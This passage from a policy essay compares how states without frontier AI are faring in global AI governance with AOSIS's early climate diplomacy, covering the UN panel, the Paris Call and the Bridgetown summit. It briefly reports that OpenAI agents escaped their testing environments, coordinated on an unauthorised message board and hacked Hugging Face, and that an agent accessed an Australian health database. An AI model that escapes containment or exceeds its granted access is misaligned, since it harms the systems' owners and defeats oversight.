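Pooling would certainly help regulators with very small staffs. But it would give the islands little leverage over a frontier developer, because losing every small island customer would barely affect the company's business. The Pacific Islands Forum could draw on the markets of Australia and New Zealand, but larger partners have their own preferences. Both countries were members in 2015, when the Forum's leaders left 1.5°C out of their climate declaration.

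A boycott would also hurt the buyers. An island that refuses a supplier's terms may lose its cyclone warnings, while the supplier loses only a small contract. A boycott seems more likely to work for the EU or India, or for the African Union if its members could act together.

#### Hosting

Barbados tried the fourth lever by hosting a summit in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Tan, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Mottley said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. As host, Barbados could choose the subject, and it put the needs of poorer countries on the agenda alongside the control of frontier models. The summit's call to action is for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global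 South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared chips so that every country would have some basic computing power.

France had much more leverage in 2015 because it was presiding over a formal negotiation with a deadline and was in charge of drafting a treaty that governments had spent four years preparing. The powerful did not need to sign any text at Bridgetown, so they lost nothing by not signing. Hosting may still be worthwhile if the summit leads to a negotiation, which Guterres asked for at its close. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so Barbados will have to make the case for a negotiation to his successor.

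## What states without frontier AI have obtained so far

In 2024, the UN advisory body counted 118 countries that were left out of all seven of the AI initiatives it examined. These were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, a G7 statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Only G7 members could have belonged to all seven, because no other country could sign the G7 statement, so the number of countries in none of the initiatives is more informative than the number in all of them.

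AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). António Guterres counted 111 newcomers at the UN's Geneva dialogue, which suggests that most of the excluded countries have now attended at least one meeting on AI. His claim that they had never joined any discussion on AI cannot be literally true, since the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. His 111 also cannot be subtracted from the advisory body's count of 118 excluded countries, because the advisory body counted memberships and Guterres counted attendance.

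In February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at India's AI summit. The United States and China both signed it, which was easy because the declaration was voluntary and put no limits on developers.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The most durable gain for states without frontier AI has been two UN institutions, which governments agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote in August 2025.

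The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, along with occasional briefs. It does not cover military uses of AI, and it can inform policy but not prescribe it.

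The members serve as individuals, so no government has a seat. The Assembly wanted a balance of regions and genders but reserved no places for small island states or least developed countries, though both groups have reserved seats on the loss and damage fund's board.

In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's members, including two Americans. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, with the United States arguing that the panel exceeded the UN's competence. A similar objection at a COP might have stopped the panel altogether.

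The panel works quickly. In September, as the General Assembly opened, it published a brief on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions. The brief covered a July incident in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments had a UN body's account of the incident within about two months, whereas they had waited almost three years for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The IPCC is slow partly because governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown later. Governments have no such role in the AI panel, so they cannot weaken its findings, but they have not accepted them either.

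The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the annual AI for Good conference, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Any UN member could attend and speak. The co-chairs then issued a summary that did not need governments' approval, so a small delegation could not hold it up by withholding consent.

Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that a roadmap for dealing with the risks "is already in our hands". If so, the UN Dialogue needs some power to adopt ideas more than it needs new ones. It may gain a little of that power in 2027, when the co-chairs of its second meeting, in New York, are due to consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held in late July, suggests that the United States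 and China grew no closer in the summer of 2026.

### The Norwegian–Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb did not wait for the UN to produce a text. On 21 September 2026 they published a one-page statement with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the European Commission. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists their three demands:

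1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

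The third demand is the most ambitious, but the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" it, and they do not propose a threshold. The first has a different problem. The leaders direct it at companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory, and none of the signatories promised in the statement to do so. (The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models.)

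Singapore was the only AOSIS member among the first signatories of the frontier AI control call, and none of the signatories belonged to the LDC Group. More than half were European, and the others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later. Global Issues reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

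The call thus resembles the High Ambition Coalition before the Americans joined, with rich and poorer governments on the same side but none that has frontier AI. Britain may have stayed out because it had its own plans: its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. No AOSIS member belongs to the G20 in its own right, but six are African and the African Union has a seat there.

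#### A rich country with a complaint

Two days after signing, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia, a wealthy American ally with much more diplomatic influence than an atoll state, was itself affected in this case. Some rich countries may have their own complaints about AI from the start, but they may then negotiate only for themselves.

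On the same day, 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the council's presidency, arranged the meeting. The council's elected members included three least developed countries (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia) but no AOSIS member. The Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions. Either could have vetoed a resolution, though the meeting was only a briefing.

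### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron asked both governments and companies to sign. At a meeting on 9 November, they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

Counts of the signatories vary by source and date. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. On 20 November the UN counted 17 states and ten developers. Three days later Macron claimed 18 states and 11 developers. Some governments probably joined late. Published accounts mention France, Canada and Finland, but no small island state.

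This group comes closer than the other to what the High Ambition Coalition achieved in Paris in 2015, because it includes organisations that can train frontier models. But the American government, which joined the coalition in 2015, did not join this group in 2026, although some American companies did. China, Google and Meta also stayed out.

The companies' promises are weak, since they agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate" and accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. Still, for a country worried about what a particular model might do, a vague promise from its developer may be more useful than a firm demand from 32 governments that do not regulate that developer. Macron's market-access condition would give the promise some force, but it is still only a proposal.

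### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados was an obvious partner for the UN because finance ministries already knew of the Bridgetown Initiative, Prime Minister Mia Mottley's 2022 plan to reform lending to vulnerable countries. Other Caribbean officials were interested in AI too. In July 2026 the Trinidad-based Caribbean Telecommunications Union stressed the need for a structured regional framework for AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

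AI had not yet done Barbados much visible damage. Less than three weeks before the summit, Joseph (2026) reported in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* that the country's financial regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to its financial system, although they wanted closer monitoring. Mottley's example of the hacked bank was therefore a warning about the future, much as AOSIS's 1991 insurance plan had been.

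The UN's envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, gave a more immediate reason for the summit, which was that many countries cannot test models built by others or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. That is roughly six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries.

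The stark contrast between income groups is of little use for judging small islands. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, so its capacity is included in the figure for that group. The group can include both a country with one small team and a country with dozens. The same problem made AOSIS wary of an income test for the loss and damage fund.

#### Who came and what was off the agenda

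The organisers had expected about 150 people, some of them online, and turnout was well above that. The guest list included Norwegian and Finnish ministers, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN panel. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts. Delegates of that rank could report back but were unlikely to commit either government to anything new.

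The agenda left out military uses of AI. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and languages, because developing countries also fear missing out on AI's benefits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a video message that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Faster adoption would increase Microsoft's sales, but many of the governments present also wanted it.

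Guterres nevertheless said that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a small number of companies, and he repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

#### What Guterres and Mottley asked for

According to Tan, Guterres said no single model for managing AI risks would suit every country, but countries could work together better if they used the same terms, ran comparable evaluations and learned from serious accidents. Xinhua reported that he also wanted more openness about near misses. Aviation regulators have long relied on near-miss reports because they can reveal a fault before it causes a fatal accident.

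Before the summit, Gill described the framework that Guterres was proposing as something countries could use to build their own AI safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Reluctant governments may find this easier to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with Guterres's aims. He wants independent oversight of advanced models, and told reporters that AI must not develop faster than people's capacity to control its safety. A voluntary guide for national regulators would not slow any developer. Unless some governments write the framework into law, it will mainly affect the countries that buy and test models.

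Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI capacity-building, and in New Delhi in February he set its target at $3 billion. This is more than three times what donors had pledged to the loss and damage fund by April 2026, but less than 0.5 per cent of what four American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. Donors would decide how much to give, as they do with the loss and damage fund.

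Mottley was more willing to talk about compulsion. According to allAfrica, she warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" and that only governments prepared to regulate and legislate could limit the concentration of power. She demanded compensation and a "kill switch" when answering questions. She could start working on the switch without waiting for an international framework if suppliers agreed to her terms.

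#### The Call to Action

The UN had planned no negotiated outcome, so governments did not negotiate the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity line by line. Of the ideas from the summit, Xinhua attributes only the appeal for investment to the Call, and attributes the regional pools of chips and the initiative on human control to participants. Guterres supported common testing, and Mottley made the clearest demand on liability.

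Regional pools may be the most practical of these ideas. A pool could let several countries test a model in their own languages, or run an open one without depending on a foreign cloud company. It would not let them train a frontier model, and it would need money, technicians and an agreement about who can use the chips. Nobody has yet said how much the pools would cost.

Neither the United States nor China is known to have endorsed Guterres's framework by early December, and no leading AI company has publicly agreed to be bound by it. Shortly after the summit, the White House announced the American companies' promise of minimum oversight standards, but there is no sign that Bridgetown prompted it.

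### What the United States and China discussed alone

The United States and China had meanwhile made more progress with each other than with anyone else. The Center on International Cooperation describes their September agreement to set up a channel as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Norwegian–Finnish signatories had wanted governments in general to share reports of serious incidents. A channel between the United States and China gives only those two countries some of that benefit. If an American company's AI agent broke into a bank in Bridgetown, Barbados would still have to discover the breach itself or hope that someone reported it.

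Trump gave no details of the guardrails he and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

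The most specific commitment anyone described therefore concerned military AI. The organisers of the Bridgetown meeting had kept that subject off the agenda, and the General Assembly had excluded it from the UN panel's mandate, so small states could not have influenced the commitment through either the meeting or the panel.

The similarity between the leaders' language and that of the affected states is poor evidence of influence. The Norwegian–Finnish signatories and participants in Bridgetown also insisted that AI remain under human control, but China had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The phrase is also broad enough to suit governments with very different plans, and China can endorse it without giving foreign inspectors access to its models.

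The two governments may not have settled much. They have not published any common limit on what their companies may build, and an incident channel works only if they use it honestly. But the model of what powerful countries lose by settling alone implies that the other countries will have less to bargain with if the two governments' talks go further.

### What each result is worth

The table sorts the results by whether affected states got a seat, whether governments agreed on a text, whether anyone committed money, and whether developers accepted a limit.

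| Result | A seat | Agreed text | Money for affected states | Limit on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Only for individual experts | None; experts write the reports | None | None |
| Global Dialogue | Yes, for every UN member | None; the chairs write a summary | None | None |
| Norwegian–Finnish call | For any government that signs | Yes, among 32 states and the Commission | None | None, but a demand for mandatory testing |
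| Paris Call | For governments that sign | Yes, among some states and companies | None | A voluntary promise to test |
| Bridgetown summit | Yes, with an island as co-host | A call to action, not negotiated | An appeal for investment | None |
| US–China talks | No | No detailed public text | None | None made public |

Affected states have done best on the first measure, probably because giving them a seat in these forums requires little of the capability-holders. The United States lost the vote on the scientific panel but did not have to change anything at home. The Dialogue's value is harder to judge after one meeting. Officials who had never dealt with AI governance may have learned enough in Geneva to ask suppliers better questions, or met future allies there. De Brum's coalition also began with private meetings, which would not have counted toward any measure in this table.

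The Paris Call is the only result with a partial entry in the last column. It is also a club that France assembled outside the UN. Supporters of a universal forum might reply that companies would have had little reason to sign without pressure from many other governments that autumn, or without the July break-in at Hugging Face. Both explanations seem plausible. The companies have not said which mattered more, and some may have signed because they already do such tests.

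States without frontier AI have obtained the least on funding. Companies may well pay for training courses or shared chips, as they have in other countries, but such gifts also attract customers. The states still have no reliable source of funds, and nobody is obliged to provide one.

### AOSIS at a similar age

AOSIS formed in November 1990. Formal negotiations on a climate convention began the following February, and governments adopted the text in May 1992, 18 months after AOSIS formed. Vanuatu's ambassador, who chaired the alliance, also co-chaired one of the two working groups in the negotiations. Within three years of forming, AOSIS had a permanent forum and a written promise that rich countries would take the lead and help vulnerable ones pay for adaptation.

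States without frontier AI have no treaty comparable to the 1992 climate convention. If their effort began in October 2023, when Guterres appointed his advisory body, it is now three years old. They have a seat at the UN, much as AOSIS did, but their text is weaker and doesn't promise them help. The difference is smaller on limits, because the 1992 convention only encouraged rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels. None of those countries accepted a binding target until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, seven years after AOSIS was founded.

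The comparison depends heavily on the starting date. If the AI effort began with the first meeting of the Global Dialogue, it is only five months old, which is too soon to expect a treaty. AI also has no equivalent of AOSIS whose founding could serve as the starting date instead. The 118 countries that the advisory body counted have no common chair or agreed demand, and they include both buyers who want cheaper models and governments that want development to slow down.

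The politics also differed. In 1992 the United States resisted binding emission targets but still wanted a convention, and its Senate approved one within months. The present American government does not want any global body for AI. AOSIS also gives too favorable a picture of what weak groups achieve in their first years, because people remember it for having succeeded. The G77 had far more members when it demanded a "new international economic order" in the 1970s, and rich countries largely ignored the demand.

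Time also matters more in AI than in climate policy, because the technology changes faster. Coal-fired power stations worked much the same way in 1993 as in 1990, but in the three years after the Bletchley Park summit, AI developers went from selling chatbots to testing agents that broke into other organisations' computers. A rule that took seven years to negotiate might apply to systems no longer in use.

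Guterres's wish for a framework within a year is more realistic than it sounds, since governments wrote the climate convention in about 15 months. They could do so because in December 1990 the General Assembly had given them a mandate to negotiate it. For AI, the Assembly has so far mandated only an expert panel, a yearly dialogue and the consultations on common understandings in 2027.
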